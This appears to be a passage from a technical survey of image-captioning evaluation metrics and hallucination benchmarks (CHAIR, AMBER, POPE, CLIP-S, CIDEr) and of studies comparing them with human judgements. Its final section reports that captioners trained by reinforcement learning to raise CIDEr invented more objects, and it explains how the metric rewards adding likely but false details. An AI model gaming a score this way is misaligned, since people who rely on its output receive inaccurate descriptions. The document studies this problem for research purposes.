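|---|---|
| The colour orange, counted as the fruit | 80 |
| A verb form or similar, such as "seated" counted as a chair | 44 |
| A negation ("no dog") or other miscount | 3 |
| A word in another sense, such as the "vessel" in "vessel sink" counted as a boat | 114 |
| An object that is in the picture | 33 |
| A borderline member of the category | 41 |
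| Absent according to both judgements | 58 |
| Absent according to only one judgement | 41 |
| Otherwise disputed or unclear | 26 |

Of the 440 objects that CHAIR flagged, only 58 (13%) were hallucinations by the stricter standard, and 99 (23%) by the looser one. By CHAIR's count, 57.8% of the 500 captions contained a hallucinated object. The stricter standard confirmed a hallucinated object in 54 captions, about 11%.

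Those figures need some caution because the judge was a model, and two runs of the same model can share mistakes. Wang and Lai mixed in 35 objects that were really there, and the judge never called any of them absent in both runs. But they included no objects known to be absent, so the test does not show how often the judge accepts an invented object. A second model, Claude Sonnet, rechecked 60 cases and agreed on 54. The check also covered only objects that CHAIR had flagged, so the captions may contain other hallucinations. Even so, the word-matching errors alone make up 29% of the total, and they don't depend on how anyone judges the picture.

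The rate of false alarms also varies between models, which distorts comparisons more than a constant error would. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same rules removed only 9 of 431 hallucinations. Its captions averaged 92 words, against 318 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which also uses "seated" and the colour "orange" far more often. LLaVA-1.5-7B looks better on the official CHAIRs, with 50.0% against 57.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the word-matching errors reverses the order, with 49.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 46.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Most published work on preference training uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, so these false alarms probably had little effect on it. They matter more for current models, and more still when a method works, because they then make up more of the remaining count. Wang and Lai's method, which stops a model from naming objects that it probably invented, cut the 440 to 137, of which 123 were word-matching errors.

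### AMBER and Object HalBench

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to 1,004 images from outside the usual training sets, because COCO's pictures and captions may have been in models' training data. Annotators listed all visible objects, including background such as floors and carpets. They also listed absent objects that a model might hallucinate in such a scene.

The model gets the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its answer and keeps those that annotators used somewhere in the dataset, which removes words like "picture" and "side". With $M$ for the remaining objects and $A$ for the objects listed for the image, the two main scores for a caption are

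$$\mathrm{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|M \cap A|}{|M|}, \qquad \mathrm{Cover} = \frac{|M \cap A|}{|A|}$$

AMBER averages these over all images. It also reports Hal, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that are on the list of likely inventions. The 2023 results show why a single score is not enough. GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR of nine models, 4.6% against 5.5% for Qwen-VL, but 30.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL. It also covered more of the objects, 67.1% against 49.4%, and so had more chances to be wrong.

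A separate part of AMBER asks yes/no questions about objects' presence, state, number and actions, and whether two of them touch. The caption scores, however, cover only objects, and no judge checks nouns outside AMBER's vocabulary. To estimate how much this leaves out, Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5 judge every noun in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 AMBER images, again twice. It found 312 hallucinated objects, 153 of which were outside that vocabulary.

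They also tried their method for blocking suspect objects with a checker limited to AMBER's vocabulary. Hallucinations within the vocabulary fell from 159 to zero, but those outside it rose from 153 to 210, partly because the model replaced blocked words with others that the checker did not cover. Judged by AMBER's score alone, the method would have appeared to eliminate hallucination. Preference training could have a similar side effect if researchers use a fixed list to choose the better caption in each pair, though this experiment involved no training.

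Object HalBench, which many papers on preference training report, is based on COCO. It calculates the two CHAIR rates for detailed descriptions of 300 images, using eight differently worded prompts so that the result depends less on any one wording. A language model identifies the objects instead of simple word matching. This should avoid mistakes such as counting the colour orange as the fruit, but it makes the score depend on which language model is used. The labels are still COCO's, so the test doesn't cover windows, colours or positions. Papers usually report only the two hallucination rates, without coverage.

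### Tests that ask questions: POPE and MMHal-Bench

POPE tests for hallucination with yes-or-no questions instead of captions. The model answers questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and its answers are checked against COCO's labels. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes the usual version as having 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. Three variants choose the absent objects differently. The first picks them at random, the second from the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the third from those that most often occur together with what is in the picture. The third variant targets associations learned from language, such as the one between a fork and a plate.

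A model can pass such a test and still hallucinate objects in its captions. Wang and Lai took objects that models had hallucinated in captions and asked the same models whether each one was in the image. The models answered "no" for 44 to 62% of them. POPE scores also depend on how readily a model answers "yes". Lee biased the original LLaVA-1.5-7B towards "no" until it answered "yes" as often as each preference-trained version, and this alone brought its accuracy to within 0.8 points of that version's. A change in POPE accuracy after training may therefore reflect a different threshold for answering "yes", without any change in the model's ability to recognise objects.

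The labels also contain errors. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions with the answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those with the answer "no". COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, missed people behind glass, and been inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear. With corrected labels and without the ambiguous questions, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The original scores were within five points of one another, so small errors could change the ranking.

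Even a low rate of wrong labels can account for most of a good model's apparent errors, because its correct answers are counted as errors wherever the label is wrong. *SpecLook* (2026) gives an example from a system that answers some questions after a single look at the picture and examines others more closely. On POPE, 234 of its single-look answers were counted as errors under the original labels. With corrected labels, 137 of these are correct, 41 are removed as ambiguous, and 56 are still errors. CHAIR uses the same COCO labels, but its reference captions make up for some of the missing ones.

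*Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used MMHal-Bench alongside CHAIR and POPE because it covers more kinds of error. Its 96 open questions ask about such things as attributes, counts, positions and comparisons, and some presuppose an object that isn't there. Only an eighth ask for a general description. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination. GPT-4 is given a human-written answer and a list of objects in the picture, but not the picture itself, so it may mark down a true detail that is missing from both the answer and the list. With only 96 answers, a hallucination rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction.

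### Open-vocabulary measures: ALOHa and OpenCHAIR

To avoid relying on a fixed list of objects, *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract every object a caption mentions. The reference objects are those the language model extracts from the reference captions, plus any that an object detector finds in the image. A second program turns each object phrase into a vector, so that "dog" is close to "wolf" and far from "potato", and pairs the caption's objects with reference objects to maximize total similarity. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, and the caption's score is the lowest of these. ALOHa also allows for hedged wording. "A fork or knife" counts as correct if either is present, and "possibly a frisbee" does not lower the score.

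Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa on 400 captions in which experts had marked the errors. Among the captions that contained a hallucination, the object ALOHa scored lowest was a real error in 20.3% of cases, while CHAIR detected a real error in 6.7%. Both figures are low partly because the marked errors include wrong verbs and relationships, which neither measure detects. Sarto and colleagues call for new test sets that include these kinds of errors.

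On captions with one COCO object swapped for another, CHAIR scored 79.0% and ALOHa 40.0%. On a similar set with objects from outside COCO, ALOHa scored 45.2% and CHAIR 14.4%. So CHAIR's fixed list works well for the words it contains. ALOHa's matching by meaning can score hallucinated objects too highly, as it did with a hallucinated electric guitar because a reference caption mentioned an acoustic one.

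ALOHa's average precision at detecting captions with errors also depends on the language model it uses. It was 48.6% with GPT-3.5, 41.5% with Claude Instant and 38.7% with the open model Koala. Petryk and colleagues also warn that the references must cover the important details. This is a serious limit for long descriptions, because one correct detail missing from both the references and the detector's output can lower the whole caption's score.

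To get around the shortage of detailed references, OpenCHAIR uses a language model to write varied captions and an image generator to make matching pictures. The model under test describes the pictures, and a language model judges whether the original caption supports each concrete object in the description. The score is the share of objects that fail, as in CHAIRi, but over a much wider vocabulary. Its weakness is that the judge has only the original caption, not the picture. An image generator can leave out something in the caption or add a lamp that the caption doesn't mention, and a model that correctly reports the lamp may then be marked as hallucinating.

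## Studies comparing caption scores with human judgements

Counts of invented objects do not show what people think of a caption as a whole. To test whether a score reflects that opinion, researchers ask people to judge a set of captions, compute the score for the same captions and measure how often the score agrees with the judgements. The result depends on which captions people judge and on the question they answer.

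### What people judged when CIDEr was tested

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr on 4,000 pairs of candidate captions from PASCAL-50S, the photographic part of their collection. Workers saw triplets, each containing a pair of candidates and a reference caption, and chose the candidate more similar to the reference. Each pair appeared with 48 different references, three workers judged each triplet, and the candidate that won most of the triplets won the pair. Using the same 48 references, CIDEr gave the winner the higher score in 84% of pairs.

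The average hides large differences between four kinds of pairs, each of which made up a quarter of the test. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pair of captions | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human captions, one of them for a different image | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| One human and one machine caption | 92.1% | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| Two machine captions | 72.2% | 67.7% | 63.6% |
| Two correct human captions | 71.8% | 65.2% | 64.8% |

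Almost any score can identify a caption that belongs to another picture. To compare models, researchers need a score that can judge between two machine captions. On those pairs, CIDEr with 48 references agreed with human judgements about 72% of the time, more often than the older scores. But most test sets have far fewer references. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with five references, the number COCO has, and CIDEr's accuracy fell to about 65% on both of the hard kinds of pairs.

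A bigger limitation is that the workers never saw the picture, so a false caption would have counted as correct if it resembled the references more than a true one did. The 84% is therefore little evidence of whether CIDEr favours accurate captions. METEOR agreed 79.5% of the time with the other workers, who did see the picture and chose the better caption. Vedantam and colleagues report that figure alongside CIDEr's 84%, but the two groups of workers were judging different things.

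Sarto and colleagues write that the PASCAL-50S judges decided which caption better describes the image, but Hessel and colleagues had already pointed out in a footnote that the judges saw only a reference and two candidates, not the image. CLIP-S, the best known of the scores that compare a caption directly with the image, agreed with the judges on only 56.5% of the pairs with two correct human captions. That is barely better than guessing, but CLIP-S doesn't use the references, so it can't measure which of two correct captions is more like them.

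### How CLIP-S and PAC-S work

CLIP-S uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for a text. Training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes those of mismatched ones apart. Hessel and colleagues used the cosine between the two vectors as a caption score:

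$$\text{CLIP-S} = 2.5 \times \max\big(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the caption's vector and $\mathbf{v}$ is the image's. The cosines mostly lie between 0 and 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 scales them to about 0 to 1. A variant called RefCLIP-S also uses reference captions. It is the harmonic mean of CLIP-S and the highest cosine between the caption and any reference.

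CLIP is trained on captions from the web, which are often sloppy or uninformative, so it judges descriptions only roughly. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation* (2023) therefore introduces PAC-S, a score that uses CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner captions and on extra matching texts and images generated by other models. PAC-S++ is a later version. Both have variants that also use reference captions, called RefPAC-S and RefPAC-S++.

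### Ratings of short captions

In Flickr8k-Expert, unlike in PASCAL-50S, people rated captions against the image. The dataset has 17,000 expert ratings for 5,664 images, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). Researchers usually use Kendall's τ to compare caption scores with such ratings. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of caption pairs that are in the same order under both the scores and the ratings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Papers multiply it by 100.

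Sarto and colleagues collected results for dozens of scores in their survey, including these:

| Score | Uses | Flickr8k-Expert | Polaris | Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | references | 43.9 | 52.1 | 48.1 |
| SPICE | references | 44.9 | 51.0 | 44.0 |
| CLIP-S | image | 51.2 | 52.3 | 46.9 |
| RefPAC-S++ (large CLIP) | both | 57.9 | 55.6 | – |
| DENEB (large CLIP) | both | 56.8 | – | 54.3 |

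RefPAC-S++ has the highest correlation with expert judgements on Flickr8k-Expert, 57.9, of any CLIP-based score that uses reference captions. If there were no ties, this would mean that it ordered 79% of caption pairs as the experts did, compared with 72% for CIDEr.

The gap is much smaller on the two newer sets, Polaris and Nebula. CIDEr and CLIP-S are practically level on Polaris, and CIDEr is slightly ahead on Nebula, which extends Polaris to 32,978 images. Flickr8k-Expert contains no captions written by models, while Polaris has 131,000 judgements of captions by people and by ten models. The advantage of using the image therefore seems to depend on the kind of captions in the test. The way people rated the captions may also have contributed. *DENEB* (Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura, 2024) reports that the raters for Nebula judged whether a caption suited the image and its references, which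 could favour scores that also use references.

Matsuda and colleagues trained the DENEB network on the Nebula ratings, so one would expect it to do best on Nebula. It takes the image, the caption and all the references together and predicts the rating people would give. One caption in Nebula mentions "a man sitting on a stop sign", where the reference describes only three traffic signs on a post. People rated it 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DENEB scored it 0.02 and RefCLIP-S scored it 0.44. People rated another caption, "a cat on a fence", only 0.25 because it lacked detail, but DENEB scored it 0.69 and RefPAC-S scored it 0.85. Metrics of this type can score a caption too highly when it names only the most prominent object.

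### FOIL: one wrong word

FOIL tests sensitivity to hallucination more directly. It takes human captions from COCO and replaces one noun with a similar but wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". For each of 32,000 images, a score has to rank the true caption above the altered copy.

In Sarto and colleagues' survey, CIDEr scores a correct caption above a copy with one wrong object 85.7% of the time, the best result of any rule-based metric and about ten points ahead of SPICE. RefFLEUR, which has a vision-language model grade the caption using the image and the references, reaches 97.3%. CIDEr's accuracy depends heavily on the number of references. Hessel and colleagues measured 82.5% with one reference and 90.6% with four. CLIP-S got 87.2% in the same study.

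These results make CIDEr look more sensitive to hallucination than it is in ordinary use. The true caption in each pair is a COCO caption, written under the same instructions as the references. The false caption changes only one noun, so the two barely differ in style, length or detail. CIDEr can then score the true caption higher if just one reference contains the original noun. If none does, CIDEr can barely distinguish the two captions, which probably explains why extra references help so much.

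Two models' captions for the same picture usually differ by more than one noun. One model may write "puppy" where the references have "dog", while the other copies the usual phrasing but adds a ball that isn't in the picture. CIDEr can then score the false caption higher, as in the worked example with the red sofa. FOIL contains no pairs in which the true caption has the less typical wording. Even with everything else held equal, CIDEr scored the false caption at least as high as the true one in about one FOIL pair out of seven.

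The test also covers only swapped nouns, so it does not show how well a score detects distorted relationships or wholly invented elements.

### Scores for whole systems

Researchers mostly use CIDEr to compare models, not single captions. Sarto and colleagues scored 16 captioning systems on the COCO test images, along with one human caption per image. A selection shows how much the style of the captions matters:

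| Captions | Average words | CIDEr | CLIP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell (2015) | 9.1 | 97.2 | 0.715 |
| Human | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.782 |
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on COCO | 9.6 | 146.0 | 0.782 |
| InstructBLIP, brief | 10.2 | 142.2 | 0.786 |
| InstructBLIP, default prompt | 43.3 | 2.8 | 0.828 |
| LLaVA-1.5, brief | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA-1.5, default prompt | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.813 |

CIDEr scores Show and Tell, a small captioner from 2015, above people, and InstructBLIP loses nearly all its CIDEr score when it is allowed to write 43-word captions. Neither result reflects the quality of the captions. CLIP-S puts Show and Tell well below people and rises slightly for InstructBLIP's longer captions. But it gives human captions and BLIP-2 the same score, so it does not show that either is better.

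A table by Sarto and colleagues shows that CLIP-S is stable when the caption style changes. They conclude that newer scores such as CLIP-S remain reliable for longer captions, but the table cannot establish this because nobody rated these captions, and a stable score could still rank them wrongly.

### Accuracy and coverage rated separately

An overall rating combines a caption's accuracy with its coverage of the picture, which preference training can push in opposite directions. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues rated the two separately in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021), using a protocol they call THumB. They took 500 COCO test images, each with one human caption and captions from four models, and shuffled the captions so that raters did not know who or what had written them. One rater scored each caption from 1 to 5 for precision (the accuracy of what it says)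 and from 1 to 5 for recall (its coverage of the important content), and another rater checked the scores.

Raters took off precision points for hallucinations. Three of the four models described one picture as "A plate of pasta and broccoli on a table", and the caption lost a point because the table was a hallucination. When a caption called an otter a dog, the raters lowered its precision score but judged recall as if the animal were right, so that one mistake did not count twice.

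| Captions | Precision | Recall | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 110.7 |

The human captions were better on both precision and recall, yet their CIDEr score was about the same as that of the weakest model. On the public COCO leaderboard, which ranks systems by CIDEr, human captions were in 250th place at the time. For example, two models described a picture of a burst fire hydrant by writing that a red hydrant was "spewing" or "spraying" water on a street. Raters gave both captions 5 for precision but 3 for recall, because they left out the rainbow in the spray. The human caption mentioned the rainbow and got 5 for both. It had a CIDEr score of 120.5, compared with 139.2 for the "spewing" caption and 205.2 for the "spraying"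 one, so the choice of verb changed the score by 66 points even though it made no difference to the raters.

Among the four models alone, though, CIDEr gives the same ranking as human judgements of both precision and recall. But there were only four models, and each newer one had improved in several ways at once, so almost any reasonable score might have ranked them the same way.

For individual captions the relationship is weak. Kasai and colleagues computed ordinary (Pearson) correlations between each score and the ratings, here for the machine captions only:

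| Score | Precision | Recall | Total rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| SPICE | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| CLIP-S | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| RefCLIP-S | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.27 means CIDEr accounts for about 7% of the variation in precision. When the human captions are included, the correlation falls to 0.21, or about 4% of the variation. CIDEr still correlates more strongly with precision than CLIP-S does, and it also outperforms CLIP-S on FOIL when four references are used. CLIP-S correlates more strongly with recall. Kasai and colleagues suggest that using the image helps a score reflect important content that some reference writers left out. The two kinds of score partly measure different things, and RefCLIP-S, which combines them, has the highest correlation with the total.

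Four of the paper's authors did the rating. This made the ratings consistent, but the results reflect one small group's view of what is important. Rohrbach and colleagues had collected human ratings for a similar comparison in 2018, with hallucination counts as well as caption scores.

### Long captions

All these studies used short captions. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) studied long ones in *CapArena*. They first tried ratings from 1 to 5 but gave up because most captions covered the main content and raters could not grade them consistently. Instead, they asked which of two captions was better. Graduate students made 6,522 choices between descriptions by 14 vision-language models and by people. Their instructions were to weigh precision and informativeness, penalise hallucinations strictly and ignore length as far as possible. Cheng and colleagues computed a ranking from these choices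 with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies DPO.

They then used each score to choose between the same captions. The table gives the share of choices that matched a person's, counting ties as a third possible answer, and the rank correlation between the score's ranking of the models and the human ranking.

| Judge | Agreement on pairs | Correlation of model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.683 | – |
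| GPT-4o, shown a human description | 0.627 | 0.943 |
| Length alone (longer wins) | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| CLIP-S | 0.325 | −0.574 |

CIDEr does about as well as chance. If people called a fifth of the pairs ties, random answers with the same share of ties would agree with them 36% of the time. CIDEr does not improve when the choice is easy. For models far apart in the human ranking, such as GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, its agreement was 0.378, while that of GPT-4o, used as a judge, rose to 0.740. The correlation of −0.279 could easily arise by chance with 14 models, so it does not show that CIDEr reverses the true order, but it gives no reason to trust a CIDEr ranking of long captions.

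Cheng and colleagues blame the varied wording of long captions, which leaves few matching n-grams. The length penalty probably also contributes, since a description 20 words longer than its reference keeps only 0.4% of its score.

CLIP-S did even worse, contrary to the survey's conclusion about long captions. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, so it misses the end of a long description. This limit cannot fully explain the result, because a version built for longer texts also ranked the models poorly, with a correlation of −0.226. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such models cannot match fine details in a long text to the image.

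The success of length alone may simply mean that better models mentioned more, or that the students favoured longer captions despite their instructions. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage for length when art history students compared four models' descriptions of 100 artworks, judging mistakes, omissions and overall quality separately. Longer descriptions did worse on mistakes (a rank correlation of −0.27) and no better on omissions (−0.002). One wordy and inaccurate model among the four could produce much of that pattern, but the result does show that people do not always prefer longer descriptions.

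In one example, a painting shows a man in blue robes pouring water to the right of a bowed central figure. One description states this correctly, while another says the central figure is pouring. CIDEr, BLEU, METEOR and SPICE all gave the incorrect description the higher score. It names plausible people and actions but pairs them incorrectly, an error that is easy to miss when counting shared phrases or objects.

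*VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of human ratings for long captions. More than a thousand people made 32,246 judgements of captions averaging over 100 words, rating descriptiveness, relevance and fluency separately. Relevance is the rating closest to hallucination, since it covers wrong objects, attributes and relationships. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, CIDEr's Kendall correlation with relevance was 6.7 on one half of the test and −3.4 on the other. Its correlation with descriptiveness was −7.0 and 4.0. GPT-4o, given the image but no references, reached about 37 on relevance in both halves, while human judges reached 46.6 and 52.6. CIDEr is therefore practically useless for measuring how accurate long captions are or how much they cover.

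CIDEr also agreed poorly with human judgement in more recent work on video. *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026) compared scores with people's choices between long descriptions of videos with sound. CIDEr matched 47.5% of 122 choices, while guessing would match 50%. A score that uses a language model to compare content matched 77.9%. The sample is small, and CIDEr's figure has a margin of error of about nine points, but even the top of that range is only slightly better than guessing.

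In CapArena, the students also ranked GPT-4o, then a leading model, level with or above the human writers. Cheng and colleagues looked into this and found that even expert writers sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o included. CIDEr had scored machine captions above human ones years earlier, when THumB's raters still found the human captions clearly better, so its agreement with human judges on this point now does not vindicate it.

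### The case for keeping CIDEr

CIDEr is still used despite this evidence. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) found that surveys of the field typically cover the same five dominant scores plus one or two others, and *Rigel* (2026) still describes scores of this type as standard despite their weak correlation with human judgement. Habit and the need to compare with older papers partly explain this, but there are better reasons to keep using CIDEr.

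CIDEr is much faster than scores that use a large language model. Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura measured 0.4 milliseconds per caption for CIDEr, against 700 to 1,600 milliseconds for those scores. At these speeds, scoring captions for the 5,000 images of the usual COCO test set takes two seconds with CIDEr instead of one to two hours. The difference matters most during training, when a program may have to score millions of captions, and less for a final evaluation, since Cheng and colleagues' automated version of CapArena costs about $4 per model.

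CIDEr is also reproducible, because the same captions, references and rarity weights always give the same score. *CapProbe* (2026) notes that language-model judges can give different scores on different runs, and a closed model's owner can change or withdraw it. Reproducibility is a weaker argument for CIDEr now that judges with open weights have improved. Ananthram and colleagues' score, PoSh, uses an open 14-billion-parameter model to check the objects, attributes and relationships in the generated and reference descriptions against each other. It gives repeatable results at about two seconds per description, and its ranking of the CapArena models had a correlation of 0.931 with the human ranking.

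A less obvious advantage of CIDEr is that it does not depend on a vision model. Ananthram and colleagues warn that a score that relies on the image alone may share components with the captioner and therefore make the same mistakes. If both mistake a scooter for a motorcycle, the score will not penalise the error. Human references are independent evidence, provided that people wrote them. *CapProbe* points out that references for detailed captions often come from GPT-style models, which makes comparison with them partly circular.

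These advantages matter most when captions are short, each image has several human references, and the models all aim at the same style, as CIDEr assumes. Under these conditions, CIDEr has ranked captioning models in the same order as human judges, and a sudden drop in the score can show that a change to a model has broken something. CIDEr is a poor guide to whether one accurate caption is better than another, whether a model has matched people at captioning, or whether a long description is true.

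Even within those limits, most of the evidence comes from captions by models that were not under pressure to exploit the score's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues saw this problem when they opened the COCO evaluation server in 2015, and wanted people to test the submitted captions to find out whether new systems were improving or "merely over fitting to a specific metric".

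## Experiments that trained captioners to raise CIDEr

If a higher CIDEr means a more accurate caption, training a captioner to raise its CIDEr should make it hallucinate less. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues counted the invented objects in captions from the same captioners before and after such training with the usual method, which dates from 2016. Those captioners are small by today's standards, but the study is still the most direct test of this prediction.

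### Self-critical training

Researchers judge captioners by CIDEr, but they can't use it directly as the training loss. Gradient-based training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the model's weights, and CIDEr changes only when a word in the caption changes. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by using reinforcement learning.

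For each training image, the model writes two captions. It writes one, $y^s$, by picking each token at random according to its probability, and the other, $\hat{y}$, by greedy decoding, which gives its default caption. A program computes the CIDEr-D score $r$ of both, and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid v, q)$$

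The update makes the sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the default one and less probable if it scores lower. The update is larger when the two scores are further apart. The method is "self-critical" because it compares the sampled caption's score with that of the model's own default caption.

Subtracting $r(\hat{y})$ does not change the gradient on average. The probabilities of all captions add up to one, so

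$$\mathbb{E}_{y^s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid v,q)\big] = \sum_{y} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid v,q) = 0$$

and any amount taken off every sample's reward cancels out. The subtraction does make the gradient much less noisy. Without it, nearly every sampled caption would get a push upwards, since CIDEr is never negative. The objective has no KL penalty, so nothing in it keeps the model close to where it started.

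A single update can reward a hallucination. In the earlier example, the reference is "a dog on a red sofa". If the default caption is "a dog on a sofa" and the sampled one is "a dog on a red sofa with a ball", they score about 0.63 and 0.69 under the same simplified weights and CIDEr-D's length penalty. Because the sampled caption scores higher, the update makes it more probable, even though the ball is invented. The caption "a dog on a red sofa" would score 1 and be reinforced about six times as strongly, but only if the model sampled it.

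Rennie and colleagues used self-critical training to raise a simple captioner's CIDEr score on the COCO test images from 90.9 to 106.3. Its BLEU-4 and METEOR scores also rose. Training on METEOR instead raised METEOR slightly more but lowered CIDEr to 80.5. On the COCO evaluation server, a combination of four captioners raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. Self-critical training then became a common second stage after ordinary training.

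Rennie and colleagues also thought that their best captioners had become more accurate. Their main example is a picture of a boat in an unusual place, which only the combined attention models with self-critical training described correctly. They formed this impression by reading captions, not by counting errors.

### The same captioners before and after

Rohrbach and colleagues used CHAIR to count the invented objects in captions from five captioners on the 5,000 COCO test images. LRCN and FC have no attention mechanism, so they cannot weight parts of the image differently for different words. Att2In, TopDown and TopDown-BB can, and TopDown-BB also gets its image regions from an object detector.

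| Captioner | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |

CIDEr rose for all five captioners. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose for three of them, stayed the same for LRCN and fell slightly for FC. TopDown had the largest gain in CIDEr and by far the largest increase in hallucination, with about 260 more captions that contained a hallucinated object. But FC gained nearly as much CIDEr, so the size of the gain does not predict the change in hallucination.

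Some of these changes are too small to rely on. With 5,000 captions on each side, chance alone could shift CHAIRs by roughly 1.3 points, and two training runs of the same captioner can also differ. The increases for TopDown and TopDown-BB are clearly larger than 1.3 points, but the increase for Att2In is borderline, and FC's improvement could be noise.

Before self-critical training, by contrast, each of the five captioners with a higher CIDEr also hallucinated less, from LRCN with the lowest score to TopDown-BB with the highest. Rohrbach and colleagues found much the same when they removed attention and spatial features from TopDown. Its CIDEr fell from 103.4 to 81.3, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 10.8% to 25.7%. CIDEr is thus a fair guide to hallucination when captioners differ in how well they recognise objects, but the relationship no longer holds once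 captioners are trained to raise CIDEr.

The study also tested a captioner trained against a second network that tries to tell machine captions from human ones, a set-up called a generative adversarial network. This captioner had a lower CIDEr than an ordinary version (79.3 compared with 100.4), but fewer of its captions contained a hallucinated object (8.2% compared with 10.7%). In an earlier evaluation, people had judged the two versions to be of comparable quality despite the gap in CIDEr.

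### Single captions and human ratings

Rohrbach and colleagues also measured how well the CIDEr scores of individual captions correlate with the absence of hallucination. The correlation was 0.26 for FC's captions, 0.23 for Att2In's and 0.19 for TopDown's, so CIDEr accounts for between 3% and 7% of the variation. SPICE's correlations were slightly higher, from 0.22 to 0.32.

CIDEr sometimes scored the false caption higher, as with the woman on the invented bench. For a picture of a bed without a cat, TopDown wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", which scored 69.7 on CIDEr. When the researchers blocked it from naming absent objects, it wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it", which scored 52.5. SPICE scored the second caption higher.

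The study also had crowd workers rate captions from five captioners for each of 500 test images, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Three workers rated each image's captions. For each image, Rohrbach and colleagues computed the correlation between the ratings and scores of the five captions, then averaged the correlations over all the images.

| Score | Alone | With 1 − CHAIRs added | With 1 − CHAIRi added |
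|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.322 |
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.281 |

Adding the hallucination count to each caption score improved its agreement with human ratings, which means that invented objects lower people's ratings in a way the scores alone do not measure. The improvement was modest, partly because most of these short captions contain no hallucination. CIDEr agreed best with the raters, although SPICE was better at identifying captions without hallucinations, so accuracy about objects was only part of what the raters valued.

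The five captioners included TopDown before and after self-critical training. The paper gives only the correlations and omits the two versions' average ratings, which would have shown which one people preferred.

### Why hallucination might rise

Rohrbach and colleagues hypothesise that CIDEr does not penalise hallucinated objects enough, so training can raise both the score and the rate of hallucination. The arithmetic of CIDEr-D supports this. Suppose a captioner has written "a dog on a red sofa" and could add "with a ball". In this simplified example, adding the ball lowers the score by 0.31 if the reference doesn't mention one and raises it by 0.31 if it does, because the formula treats caption and reference alike. Adding it therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance that the reference mentions a ball is above one half. A captioner could maximise its reward while being wrong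 nearly half the time it adds such a detail, though someone relying on the caption would probably want it to be right much more often.

Longer captions with more objects are a less likely explanation. They could raise CHAIRs, but CHAIRi also rose for all three captioners that got worse.

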